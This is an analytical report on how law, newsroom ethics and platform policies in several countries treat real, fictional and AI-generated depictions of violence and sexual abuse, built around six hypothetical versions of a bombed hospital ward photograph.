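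Kennedy's reply was about principle, so better image generators don't refute it. But it is harder to accept if it means police fail to find children who are being abused. One compromise is to make the defendant prove that no child was involved, as the PROTECT Act does. A defendant who generated the picture may be able to show the prompt and the model, but one who only downloaded it probably can't, an objection Kennedy had already raised to an earlier version of the defence. Pfefferkorn would rather have Congress invest in technology for authenticating where images came from. Even at its strongest, the argument about finding real victims supports banning only pictures that look like photographs, because investigators wouldn't mistake a cartoon for a picture of a real child.

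Whether generated images lead people to abuse children remains uncertain. The Anderegg judges reviewed the research and found it inconclusive. In a study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people convicted of possession in federal child pornography cases had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That figure can't show what caused the conduct, and it doesn't describe people who had only looked at generated images.

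### Dogfights and video games

There is no general exception for recordings of violence like the one for recordings of child abuse. In 1999 Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress was mainly concerned about "crush videos", in which people torture small animals to death for viewers with a sexual interest in it. But the first case to reach the Supreme Court was that of Robert Stevens, who sold videos of pit bulls fighting and attacking other animals. Some of the footage came from Japan, where such fights were allegedly legal, and some was decades old.

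The government argued in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) that the Court should treat videos of animal cruelty like child pornography, by weighing their value against their harm to society. Eight of the nine justices refused. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts can't remove speech from the First Amendment whenever they think it does more harm than good. He described *Ferber*, the child pornography case, as special because the market was intrinsically linked to the abuse. The 1999 law at issue in *Stevens* required no such link. It covered pictures of any animal killing that was illegal where someone sold or owned the picture, so a hunting video could be criminal in a place that bans hunting.

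Later that year, Congress passed a narrower law that covers only obscene images of actual conduct in which people crush, burn, drown or similarly injure living animals. It is one of the clearest examples of an American law that requires a real event. The law would not cover a generated crush video that looked identical to a real one, although the video might still be obscene under other laws.

A 2005 California law restricted fictional violence by banning the sale or rental to minors of video games in which players could kill, maim or sexually assault the image of a human being in an especially offensive way. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that obscenity covers only sexual material and that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, citing *Grimm's Fairy Tales* as an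 example. The studies California cited found correlations between violent games and aggression, but the effects were small and researchers had found similar ones for cartoons.

Together these cases make it very difficult for an American legislature to ban any of the six hospital pictures just because it is violent. That is true of the press photograph (A) as well as the film still (B) and the novel's illustration (C), so showing a real event doesn't by itself reduce an image's protection. A law against recordings of killings committed for an audience would be the most likely to survive, since the recording is then part of the crime. But Roberts warned against adding new exceptions freely, and the Court has never ruled on such a law.

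### If it looks real

British law on child abuse images dropped the requirement of a real child in 1994, long before image generators existed. The Protection of Children Act 1978 at first covered only indecent photographs. Parliament then added the *pseudo-photograph*, an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. If the picture gives the impression that the person in it is a child, courts in England and Wales must treat it as showing a child. The law therefore treats a photorealistic generated image like a real photograph. The maximum sentence for making or distributing either is ten years, and prosecutors don't have to find out whether the child exists.

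The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings and other images that don't look like photographs. It expressly includes imaginary children, but its threshold is higher. The image must be both pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must show specified acts or focus on specified parts of the body. The maximum sentence is three years. Which of the two laws applies depends on whether the image looks like a photograph, roughly as the American cases depend on whether a real child was involved.

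This solves the investigators' problem in court, though the police still need to know whether there is a child to rescue. It also means that someone who generated an entirely artificial picture may face the same charge as someone who photographed a crime, although judges can take the difference into account when sentencing.

England and Wales take a similar approach to violent pornography. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 bans possession of certain extreme pornographic images, including ones that show acts threatening a person's life. The depiction must be explicit and realistic, and a reasonable person must think that the people in it are real, but the ban applies even if nobody was in danger. Films that the British Board of Film Classification has approved are exempt, but someone who extracts a scene from one purely for sexual arousal can lose the exemption, even if the frames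 are unchanged.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies this approach to ordinary violence. It requires online services that children are likely to use to protect them from several kinds of content, including depictions of "real or realistic" serious violence against a person or serious injury in graphic detail. It also covers realistic depictions of serious violence against fictional creatures. These duties have applied since July 25, 2025, and the regulator Ofcom enforces them. The Act doesn't require platforms to hide such pictures from adults.

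If the injuries in the hospital ward are serious and graphic, all six versions could fall under this rule. That is mostly reasonable for young children, but less so for a 16-year-old who wants to know about a war, because the rule treats a photograph of the war the same as a frame from a horror film. The Act partly deals with this by exempting news publishers' own content, but the exemption doesn't cover a witness who posts her own photograph of the ward.

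### If it looks like you

Until recently, many places had no law against sexual deepfakes of adults. Mohlin (2025) describes a New York case in which a man named Carey copied photographs of former classmates from social media, put their faces into pornographic videos and posted the results with their names, addresses and phone numbers. Prosecutors found that New York had no law against such manipulated images. They could charge him under child abuse image laws only because they identified one underage victim.

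The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. According to Jotwell, it covers both real and AI-generated images. The Act calls the latter "digital forgeries" and defines them as images made or altered by technical means that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic depiction of the person shown. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

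The Act treats recordings and forgeries of adults slightly differently. For a recording, prosecutors must show that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained it. For a forgery, they must show that the person shown didn't consent to its publication. This makes sense, because a forgery doesn't record a private moment that anyone could have intruded on. In either case, the person who published it must have intended or caused harm, and the Act makes an exception for matters of public concern.

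In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, Sobel (2026) argues that most laws against pornographic deepfakes mistakenly treat the wrong as deception, as the word "forgery" suggests. Photographs and videos record events, he writes, while deepfakes only depict them. He says these laws borrow the language of false statements, but their real aim is to ban certain outrageous depictions, which do harm whether or not anyone believes them. He thinks that aim is right. But American courts are suspicious of laws that forbid expression because it is outrageous, and Sobel says they have avoided the problem in cases such as those involving morphed child abuse images by pretending that fictional depictions are factual records.

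His argument matters for labeled deepfakes, because a label doesn't undo the humiliation. Someone who wrote "AI-generated" across an intimate deepfake could argue that no reasonable viewer would think it was authentic. A law explicitly written to protect people from unwanted sexual depictions would avoid this loophole, but it would face a more direct First Amendment challenge.

Since December 2, 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers the systems and their use, not possession of the pictures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling a system intended for this purpose, or a general image generator that foreseeably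 and reproducibly makes such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Under the regulation, realism depends on the person shown, not the scene. A convincing naked body counts even if the background is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's real one, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body doesn't count. A woman whose face appears on a realistic nude floating in space would therefore be protected, although nobody could believe that the picture recorded an event. The rule also excludes someone who only brightens an existing intimate photograph, because that exposes nothing new.

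A parallel ban on systems that generate child abuse material doesn't require an identifiable child. It relies on the definitions in a 2011 directive, which include realistic images of children who don't exist. That directive lets member states exempt images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, provided he used no material showing a real or apparent child to make them and there is no risk of them spreading. A country that used this option would come close to the result in *Anderegg*, and its law would also settle the training-data question.

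### When the killer holds the camera

Australia's law on *abhorrent violent material* applies only to recordings of real events, and it also depends on who recorded them. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Within weeks the Australian parliament passed the law, which has been in force since April 2019. It makes it a crime for internet and hosting companies to fail to remove such material quickly, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

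The material must record or stream a terrorist act, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape or kidnapping, and reasonable people must regard it as offensive. Its maker must also have carried out the violence, or helped, conspired or attempted to do so. The Hamas attackers' body-camera footage fits this definition, but a bystander's video of the same killings and the press photograph of the hospital ward don't. A generated depiction of a massacre isn't covered either, because it isn't a recording. A genuine recording is still covered after editing, such as when an attacker's supporters add music or enhance the picture. The law provides defences for news reporting in the public interest, research and artistic work.

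This is close to the reasoning in Ferber, although the victims here are mostly adults and the images aren't sexual. The attacker films partly to reach an audience, so removing the footage takes away some of what he wanted. That reason applies much less to a witness who films to show what happened. But the rule is hard to apply quickly. A moderator who receives a shaky video of a shooting may not know who held the camera, and may need time to rule out a convincing generated imitation.

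### A duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people and organisations that use an AI system professionally to make or alter a *deep fake* to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines the term more broadly than usual, to cover generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to be authentic. A generated picture of a wrecked hospital in a named city could therefore qualify even if nobody in it is recognisable. The disclosure must be clear and must reach viewers by the time they first see the picture.

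The duty is lighter if the picture is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker must still disclose that the work contains generated or manipulated content, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it, perhaps in the credits of a film or at the front of a novel. Because the work's nature must be evident, presentation matters. The novelist's illustration of a ward (C) qualifies in the novel, but a publisher who posts the same file by itself as an advertisement may need a more prominent notice. Art that deliberately imitates documentary photography is a harder case, because it isn't always evidently art.

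The duty to disclose deepfakes took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that provide image generators must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to add these marks, while the disclosure duty was not delayed. Nobody has to retroactively label a deepfake made before August 2, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), so the generated pictures from the first weeks of the Iran war are exempt.

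The duty also doesn't cover several of the pictures that cause trouble. The photograph of another war (E) needs no label because AI didn't make it, though it misleads people as badly as the generated one. The duty also doesn't apply to a private person who makes a deepfake for fun, because that isn't professional use, or to someone who reposts a labelled picture without its label, because they haven't used an AI system. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026) points out that the law places its duties on "deployers" generally and not on platforms specifically. The rule does work well for the survivors' picture (F), however. It requires the lawyers who publish it to say that it is generated, and lets them add that the testimony behind it is true.

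The laws differ as follows on the four facts and on whether they need a real person:

| Law | Origin | Event | Presentation | Appearance | Real person needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: child abuse recordings (Ferber, Osborne) | A recording | A real child took part; the act may be simulated | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Yes |
| US: morphed images of children | Altered or generated | Not needed | Irrelevant | The child must be recognisable | Yes |
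| US: "indistinguishable" computer images | Digital or computer-generated | Not needed, but proof that no child was used is a defence | Irrelevant | Decisive | Only through the defence |
| US: obscene images of minors | Any | Not needed | Can matter, because the work is judged as a whole | Need not look real | No |
| US: offering material as real child pornography | Any | Not needed | Decisive | Irrelevant | No |
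| US: animal crush videos | A recording | Decisive | Matters through the obscenity test | Irrelevant | No, but a real animal |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Recorded, altered or generated | Not needed | A label's effect is uncertain | A forgery must look authentic | Yes |
| England and Wales: pseudo-photographs | Any | Not needed | Irrelevant | Decisive | No |
| England and Wales: non-photographic images of children | Any | Not needed | Can matter, as part of the context | Must not look like a photograph | No |
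| England and Wales: extreme pornography | Any | Not needed | Approved films are exempt | Decisive | No |
| UK: Online Safety Act, violence | Any | Either real or realistic | News publishers are exempt | Decisive if the violence isn't real | No |
| EU: ban on nudification systems | AI | Not needed | Irrelevant | The body must look realistic | Yes |
| EU: ban on systems that make child abuse material | AI | Not needed | Irrelevant | An invented child must look realistic | No |
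| Australia: abhorrent violent material | A recording by someone involved | Decisive | Defences for news, research and art | Irrelevant | Yes |
| EU: deepfake disclosure | AI | Not needed | Lighter duty for evident art, fiction and satire | Must falsely appear authentic | No; places, objects and events also count |

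## Why do news organisations publish pictures of real violence but reject generated ones?

The law mostly leaves this choice to editors. A newspaper may print the press photograph of the bombed ward (A), and it can usually print a generated one too, though it must disclose that the picture is generated where the EU's rule applies. Newsrooms are stricter than the law about both kinds of picture. They debate pictures of real deaths case by case and publish a few, but they almost always refuse generated pictures of news events, even ones that nobody would find upsetting.

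### Which deaths to show

On March 6, 2022, Russian mortar fire hit civilians fleeing Irpin, a town near Kyiv. It killed a woman and her two children and fatally wounded a friend travelling with them. Lynsey Addario, working for The New York Times, photographed all four on the ground near their luggage, with soldiers kneeling over the friend. The next day the paper ran the picture across five columns at the top of the front page, according to Columbia Journalism Review. PetaPixel's *How Journalists Decide Which Sensitive War Photos Get Published* (2022) reports that the photo editors had decided that "exposing the war's brutality outweighed decorum".

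The code of ethics of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, lists most of what editors weigh in a case like this. Under the code, photographers should treat everyone they show with dignity and victims of crime or tragedy with compassion. They may intrude on private grief only when the public has an overriding need to see it. The code doesn't require consent, and in Irpin nobody could have given it in time. The woman's husband, Serhiy Perebyinis, was in another part of Ukraine and learned of the deaths from pictures on Twitter, where he recognised the family's luggage. He later told the Times that the whole world should know what was happening. But he might instead have felt as the Catsouras family did, and the editors couldn't have known when they laid out the page.

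A few days after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, two standards editors described their decisions to Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute. John Daniszewski of the Associated Press (AP) said that his colleagues discuss whether the news value of each very graphic picture justifies showing it. They hold back many pictures of mangled bodies out of respect for the audience, the victims and the families. AP is less restrictive with material it sends to other newsrooms, which can make their own decisions, and it flags graphic videos for them. Claudia Milne of CBS News said that her network might blur the faces of the dead, usually warns viewers first, and avoids using the worst pictures in headlines or running them repeatedly as background. She also favored restraint for a practical reason, because a picture doesn't inform people if it is so awful that they turn away.

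AP also considers who benefits from a picture. It avoids showing hostages in ways that would help their captors, with occasional exceptions to prove that someone is alive. The reasoning behind Australia's law on footage filmed by attackers is similar.

Editors can also choose a less explicit frame of the same event, or crop the one they have. An Irish news site carried Bauder's AP report on the Times decision, *Graphic NYT front page illustrates reality of the war, newspaper says*, with a different photograph from Irpin, in which a sheet covers the body and only a bloody hand is visible. Readers can still see that civilians died there but not who they were, which spares a family but makes the death easier to forget.

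News organisations often don't publish pictures of real violence. The Canadian Broadcast Standards Council's *Cellphone video of school stabbing should not have aired* explains that two Canadian stations broke the industry's codes by broadcasting a mobile phone video of the stabbing, because viewers didn't need it to understand the story. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, traditional news organisations showed him throwing a hat to the audience just before the shooting, but not the moment he was shot. Bauder (2025), in *Graphic video of Kirk shooting was everywhere online*, asks whether their caution made any difference, since the full video was all over social media. It probably spared few people the sight, but it meant that news organisations weren't using a man's death to attract an audience, which is a reason for restraint whether or not the video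 is available elsewhere.

Several of these reasons for holding a picture back don't apply if the picture is invented. The illustration for the novel (C) might still need a warning, but it involves no grieving family and nobody whose dignity an editor could violate. Editors are still no more relaxed about generated violence, because their reason for publishing pictures like Addario's doesn't apply to generated ones.

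### What a recording can prove

In 2013 The New York Times published a video of Syrian rebels shooting seven captured government soldiers. One of the gunmen, Haisam Omar Sakhanh, had by then gone to Sweden, where prosecutors later charged him with war crimes. He argued that he had carried out a death sentence passed by a rebel court. But the evidence showed that the soldiers were shot less than two days after their capture. The Swedish court concluded that this was too little time for a fair trial, and in 2017 it sentenced him to life in prison.

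The person who filmed those killings presumably didn't mean to help a Swedish prosecutor. But a recording can serve as evidence whatever its maker intended, which is the advantage of what Hausken calls detection.

Also in 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos posted on social media that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to. He died in 2021 without standing trial.

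That same year, YouTube's new software for finding extremist videos removed thousands of videos that Syrians had posted to document the war. The Syrian Archive, which copies and catalogues such footage, helped get many of them restored. Others were harder to recover because some of the people who had filmed them were dead or had lost the originals. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports and found that about 11% were gone. A rule that removes the most gruesome footage will tend to remove the best evidence of the worst crimes. Deleting the same number of horror film clips would have been a much smaller loss.

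This is a strong argument for keeping recordings but a weaker one for publishing them, since a prosecutor can use a recording the public hasn't seen. Sometimes, though, the authorities act only because the public has seen it. In their first statement about George Floyd's death, the Minneapolis police described a "medical incident". A bystander's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. Holman and colleagues, who generally want people to see fewer graphic images, accept that the video led to reforms and to the officers being held responsible.

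### Does looking do any good?

Few pictures of violence lead to a trial. Editors who print the others usually hope that readers will care more about the war and perhaps do something about it. The American essayist Susan Sontag spent much of her career doubting that pictures have this effect. In *On Photography* (1977) she argued that repeated exposure to pictures of atrocity deadens people's response. In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003) she was no longer sure of that, but she pointed out that a photograph of dead children can make one person want peace and another want revenge. During the wars in Yugoslavia, she wrote, Serb and Croat propagandists passed round the same photographs of children killed in the shelling of a village, with different captions. She also noticed that newspapers are more willing to show the faces of the dead when they are far away and foreign.

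Sontag suggested that only people who could relieve extreme suffering, or learn from it, have a right to look at it, and that the rest of us are voyeurs whether we mean to be or not. Taken literally, that would rule out most newspaper readers. But she didn't want editors to stop publishing such pictures, because she thought that adults had no right to be ignorant of what people do to each other, and that images of atrocities should haunt us.

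Sontag ended the book by discussing an invented image, *Dead Troops Talk* (1992) by the Canadian artist Jeff Wall. The huge staged photograph shows Soviet soldiers killed in an ambush in Afghanistan, who chat and joke with each other and ignore the viewer. Sontag admired it as a picture about war, though she called it the opposite of a document. If she was right, an invented picture can make people think about war even though it isn't evidence. Making people think is a reason to hang the picture in a gallery, but not to print it beside a report on Afghanistan.

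The evidence that graphic pictures lead people to help is poor. Holman and colleagues conclude that no rigorous studies support this, while several link such pictures to distress. They cite one small experiment in which students felt anger and disgust at scenes from a mass execution by the Islamic State group. Those feelings were associated with greater moral sensitivity and more desire for government intervention. But wanting a government to act isn't the same as helping anyone, and the intervention could be the revenge that Sontag worried about. Holman and colleagues also argue that if graphic images prevented violence, there should be less of it by now, given how many people share them, but that doesn't follow, because there might have been more violence without them.

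The best evidence that a picture can move people without being gory comes from the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who drowned in 2015. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose roughly 55-fold within a week of newspapers printing it. Most of the increase was gone about six weeks later. This wasn't an experiment, and other news about refugees may have contributed. It also matters that the boy was real. If he had turned out to be generated, people who gave because of him would have had good reason to feel cheated, even though the refugees needed the money just as much.

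So editors can't claim to know that a graphic picture will do good. Their stronger reason for publishing one is that it shows readers something true about an event they have an interest in judging, which a generated picture can't do by itself.

### The rules on generated pictures

Under the rules Barrett explains in *Standards around generative AI*, AP staff must treat any generative AI output as unvetted source material, and they may not use AI to add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it. AP won't distribute a generated image that it knows or suspects to be a false depiction of reality unless the image is the subject of a story and the caption clearly labels it. AP could therefore show the generated picture of a ward that someone posted as news (D) in an article exposing it as a fake. Journalists shouldn't use material if they have any doubt that it is authentic.

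Other organisations have similar rules. Eric Wishart of the French agency AFP, writing for Hong Kong Baptist University, says that AFP doesn't publish content created directly by AI. According to *A Message on A.I* (2024), the photographers' cooperative Magnum Photos has kept synthetic images out of its 77-year-old archive, which it reserves for photographs that are taken by humans and reflect real events.

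These rules mostly extend older ones. Reuters' *Standards & Values* bans altering pictures beyond normal preparation, and under the NPPA's code, photographers should resist staged photo opportunities. In March 2024 several agencies withdrew a family photograph of the Princess of Wales because someone had edited it too much. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* points out that the picture fell short of the agencies' standards, which didn't mean it was fake or generated by AI. The agencies object to any misrepresentation of what was in front of the camera, whatever technique was used. Fisher and colleagues recommend roughly the same technology-neutral approach for platforms.

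A photograph in a news report implies that a camera was there. World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, holds that generative tools can't create photographs. A label can correct the false impression a generated image gives, but once an agency supplies both photographs and generated images, its clients have to rely on the label every time, and labels go missing, as they did with Islam Nour's artworks. An agency has more to lose from this than a magazine, because thousands of editors who didn't witness the events print its pictures on trust.

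AP has been more permissive about text. It later began experimenting with AI translation of its stories into Spanish, with a Spanish-speaking editor correcting the translations, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. The two policies are consistent because the editor can check a translation against the original story, while a generated picture of yesterday's air strike has no original to check it against.

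The case for a ban is weakest for pictures that were never presented as documenting anything, like NRK's power lines. In advice quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, France's press council, the CDJM, accepts generated drawings and reconstructions if the audience is left in no doubt about what they are. That seems the better rule in principle, but an editor on a deadline can apply a total ban without guessing what readers will assume.

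### Protesters without faces

Amnesty International gave the best-known argument for breaking the rule. In spring 2023 its Norwegian branch marked two years since the violent police response to mass protests in Colombia by posting generated pictures, one of which showed police dragging away a woman draped in the national flag. The pictures were labelled as AI-generated but still provoked a backlash, as Jumbert describes in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Critics noticed that the stripes on the flag were in the wrong order and the police uniforms were out of date. Photojournalists asked what credibility an organisation would have left if it published invented pictures of abuses it wanted people to believe in. Amnesty removed the pictures, saying it didn't want the criticism to distract from the victims.

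Amnesty said it had used AI to protect protesters from retribution by the state. This is a serious reason, because the police can use a photograph to identify the woman, just as a prosecutor can use it to identify the officer. But photographers have long protected people by shooting from behind, cropping or blurring faces, and a blurred photograph still shows that an arrest took place. Photographers had also covered the Colombian protests extensively, so Amnesty had real pictures to choose from. The argument is stronger for Human Rights Myanmar, because taking out a camera there is itself dangerous.

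Humanitarian organisations are much more reluctant than they were a few decades ago to show bodily harm, or children in vulnerable situations, according to *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering* (2025). Generated pictures seem to offer a way to depict suffering without exposing real children. Plan International, a children's charity, defended a 2023 campaign by saying that generated pictures protected "the privacy and dignity of real girls". It has since adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*.

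The old photographs raised problems beyond privacy. *Intelligences artificielles génératives et représentations humanitaires* recounts how fundraising campaigns since the Biafra famine of the late 1960s have relied on the figure of a starving child alone, often cropped out of context. Image models learned from pictures like these. A generated version exposes no actual child, but it can still demean the people it is meant to represent, for the reasons Patridge gives about social meaning.

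### Pictures of what no camera saw

The generated pictures of Australia's offshore detention camps in *Exhibit A-i* are easier to defend than Amnesty's, because the lawyers behind them had few real photographs to use instead. Showing nothing would also have had a drawback, since a government that keeps cameras out of a camp benefits if editors only run stories that have photographs.

The pictures aren't evidence in the way the Syrian video was. Suppose a survivor describes a guard beating a man, and a designer turns her statement into a picture. The designer could have made an equally convincing one if she had lied or misremembered. In Fallis's terms, the picture carries no information about the beating beyond what was in her statement. If she looks at it and says it was like that, she adds to her testimony with the picture's help, as she might with a sketch. But the picture must also show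 many things she never mentioned, such as the pattern of the fence and the expression on the guard's face. The software supplied those, and nobody looking at the picture can tell them from the parts she remembers.

This creates a risk for survivors who are telling the truth. If a former guard can show that the fence in a generated image is wrong, he can use the mistake to attack the witness's whole account, even though the witness never mentioned a fence and a written statement would have left it out. The flag in Amnesty's image was a mistake of this kind.

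The United Nations took down a video about sexual violence in conflict that included generated re-enactments after the Guardian asked about it. The UN said that mixing real footage with nearly real generated material could put the integrity of information at risk. Viewers who see the two together may believe the re-enactments or doubt the real footage.

News organisations publish courtroom sketches without much worry, though these are also reconstructions. An artist draws a real event in a room that cameras can't enter, and everyone can see that it's a drawing, even without the caption. The lawyers behind *Exhibit A-i* could have commissioned drawings. Presumably they wanted pictures that looked like photographs because those have more force, but much of that force comes from viewers' experience of photographs as recordings. Such pictures may be acceptable in a campaign or an exhibition,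 with the statements alongside, if the survivors want them. The risk is greater in a news report, so a drawing seems the safer choice there. It protects the witness equally well, and nobody who reposts it can pass it off as a photograph.

### What readers think they saw

Editors also worry that readers will trust them less if they publish generated pictures. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,870 adults in the UK. Everyone read the same real article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, about the use of the National Guard against protesters in Los Angeles. Some saw it with the original agency photograph, with or without a credit. Others saw it with a closely matched picture made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a label identifying it as AI-generated. All participants then chose whether to sign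 up for the site's newsletter, said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated, and rated the site's quality.

The kind of picture made no detectable difference to sign-ups, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four groups. The study was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. But people were remarkably bad at telling what they had seen:

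| Picture shown | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Agency photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Agency photograph, credited | 42.9% |
| Generated picture, no label | 45.8% |
| Generated picture, labelled | 51.6% |

About half of the respondents who saw a picture with "AI-generated image" printed under it said it was not AI-generated. Respondents had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing.

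People's beliefs about the picture were associated with a much larger difference than the picture they had seen. Those who thought it was generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and thought less of the site, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues also say that generated pictures raise demand by about 10 points when they go unnoticed. This is mostly the same finding again, so it gives publishers little reason to use generated pictures secretly. People who were wrong about a generated picture thought it was real, while those who were wrong about the photograph thought it was generated, so the two groups differ in what they believed as well as in what they saw. Among people who believed the same thing, which picture they had seen made no difference.

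The 10-point gap also doesn't show that suspicion drives readers away. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, but not the beliefs, and someone who already distrusts the media may both skip the newsletter and assume that the photograph is fake. A further analysis, which used only the change in belief caused by the label, found that suspicion lowered ratings of the site's quality, but the result for sign-ups was too imprecise to tell whether suspicion affected them. The label may also have hurt the site directly by suggesting that it cuts corners. One respondent thought the label meant that AI had written the whole article. Anyone who publishes survivors' testimony beside generated pictures has most reason to fear that reaction.

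The experiment used one article, one pair of pictures and no graphic violence, so it can't show how readers would react to a generated picture of a massacre. But its results make the agencies' rules harder to defend purely as a way of winning trust. The Conversation had used a genuine photograph and credited the photographer by name, but 43% of the people who saw that version said a machine had made the picture.

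## How do platform rules treat real, fictional and generated violence?

Platforms, unlike editors, have to judge pictures that their users have already posted, usually without knowing where the pictures came from. The large platforms restrict real violence more strictly than fictional violence, but they also make exceptions for real violence that they don't make for fiction. Many of their rules on generated pictures are newer and concern deception rather than gore.

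### Meta's policy

Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, is the most explicit. Meta removes some images, shows others only to adults behind a warning screen, and shows a milder group only to adults but without a warning. The treatment depends on what the image shows, whether it is a video or a still, whether the setting is medical, and whether the people in it are fictional.

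| What the image shows | Video of real people | Still of real people | Fictional people, video or still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismemberment, exposed organs, charred bodies or throat-slitting, outside a medical setting | Removed | Warning, adults only | Adults only |
| The same, in a medical setting | Warning, adults only | Warning, adults only | Adults only |
| A violent death, its aftermath or a life-threatening event | Warning, adults only | Warning, adults only | Adults only |
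| Brutality, such as violence against someone tied up | Warning, adults only | Warning, adults only | No limit listed, unless it threatens life |
| A knife or nail piercing the skin | Warning, adults only | Warning, adults only | Adults only, if photorealistic |
| An uncovered dead body with no sign of violence | Adults only | Adults only | No limit listed |

Meta takes down a video of a dismembered body in the street, keeps a photograph of the same body behind a warning, and lets any adult watch a film scene that looks just like the video. It gives no reason for treating videos more strictly than photographs. Perhaps it is thinking of killers who film their own attacks, but the rule also applies to a bystander's phone footage.

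Meta calls imagery photorealistic if it closely resembles a photograph or video of a real person. This distinction affects only how Meta treats less serious content. For example, Meta lets anyone see a cartoon of a nail through a hand, but it restricts images of dismemberment to adults whether they are cartoons or realistic.

Some of Meta's rules protect only real people. Meta removes images of a violent death if a relative asks and a police record, death certificate, media report or partner organisation confirms the death. Such a rule could have helped the Catsouras family. Meta also removes comments that express pleasure at someone's suffering, but for images of people this applies only if the image gets a warning screen. Fictional images don't get one, so horror fans can cheer the violence in them. Unfortunately, people can also gloat over a generated massacre of a real ethnic minority,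 unless they break another rule, such as the one on hateful conduct.

### The hospital ward under Meta's policy

Applied to the six pictures of the bombed ward, the policy gives these results:

| Version | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A. Press photograph | Warning, adults only | It shows the aftermath of violent deaths |
| B. Film still | Adults only | The people are fictional |
| C. Generated art for a novel | Adults only | The people are fictional |
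| D. The same picture posted as news | Adults only if moderators know that the people are invented; probably a warning as well if they don't | Meta has no stated rule for cases of doubt |
| E. Photograph of another war | Warning, adults only | The deaths are real, whatever the caption says |
| F. Generated picture built from testimony | Adults only at least; a warning is uncertain | It represents real people but doesn't record them |

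The policy contains no rule about AI. An image's treatment depends on whether the people in it are fictional, which nobody can tell by looking at a photorealistic picture. If a moderator knows that D is generated, she should apparently give it the milder treatment, although viewers who take it for news may be as upset as they would be by A. If she doesn't know, the policy doesn't specify what she should assume.

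Meta has a rule for a similar doubt about nudity. It bans much photorealistic nudity, and moderators who can't tell whether an image is photorealistic presume that it is, according to *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. For violence, presuming that a realistic image is real would make sense when deciding whether to add a warning screen, because at worst viewers would have to click through an unnecessary warning to see a film still. The same presumption would be riskier for removal, since Meta might then delete legitimate film clips.

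The category of "fictional people" also fits some generated pictures badly. A realistic picture of a named journalist's execution shows a real person in an invented death. F depicts real deaths, though the faces may not be anyone's. The policy doesn't settle either case, but it could reasonably treat both as depictions of real people because each involves living people who could object.

### YouTube, X and TikTok

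YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* generally allow dramatised violence if the video, its title or its description shows that it isn't real, or if this is obvious, as with a cartoon. But YouTube bans dramatised footage of anything its guidelines prohibit if viewers don't get enough context to recognise that it is dramatised. This handles version D better than Meta's rules do, because someone who posts a generated massacre as news has left out the context that YouTube requires. The requirement is also easy for honest users to meet, since a film-maker can add a few words to a title.

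YouTube may also age-restrict violence that is clearly fictional, such as graphic torture scenes. It is more likely to do so for scenes with human actors than for animation or video games. A photorealistic generated scene has no actors and isn't animation in the usual sense, so moderators have to decide whether it more closely resembles acted footage or animation.

YouTube considers purpose and context when judging footage of real violence. It may remove footage of people injured in a road accident, but only age-restrict the same footage if accompanying news coverage explains what happened. It may also allow graphic footage from war zones. However, it may refuse recordings of violent sexual assaults, and footage that attackers film during a deadly event, even if the uploader has an educational purpose. Australia's law on abhorrent violent material similarly singles out attackers' recordings,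 but has a defence for news reporting.

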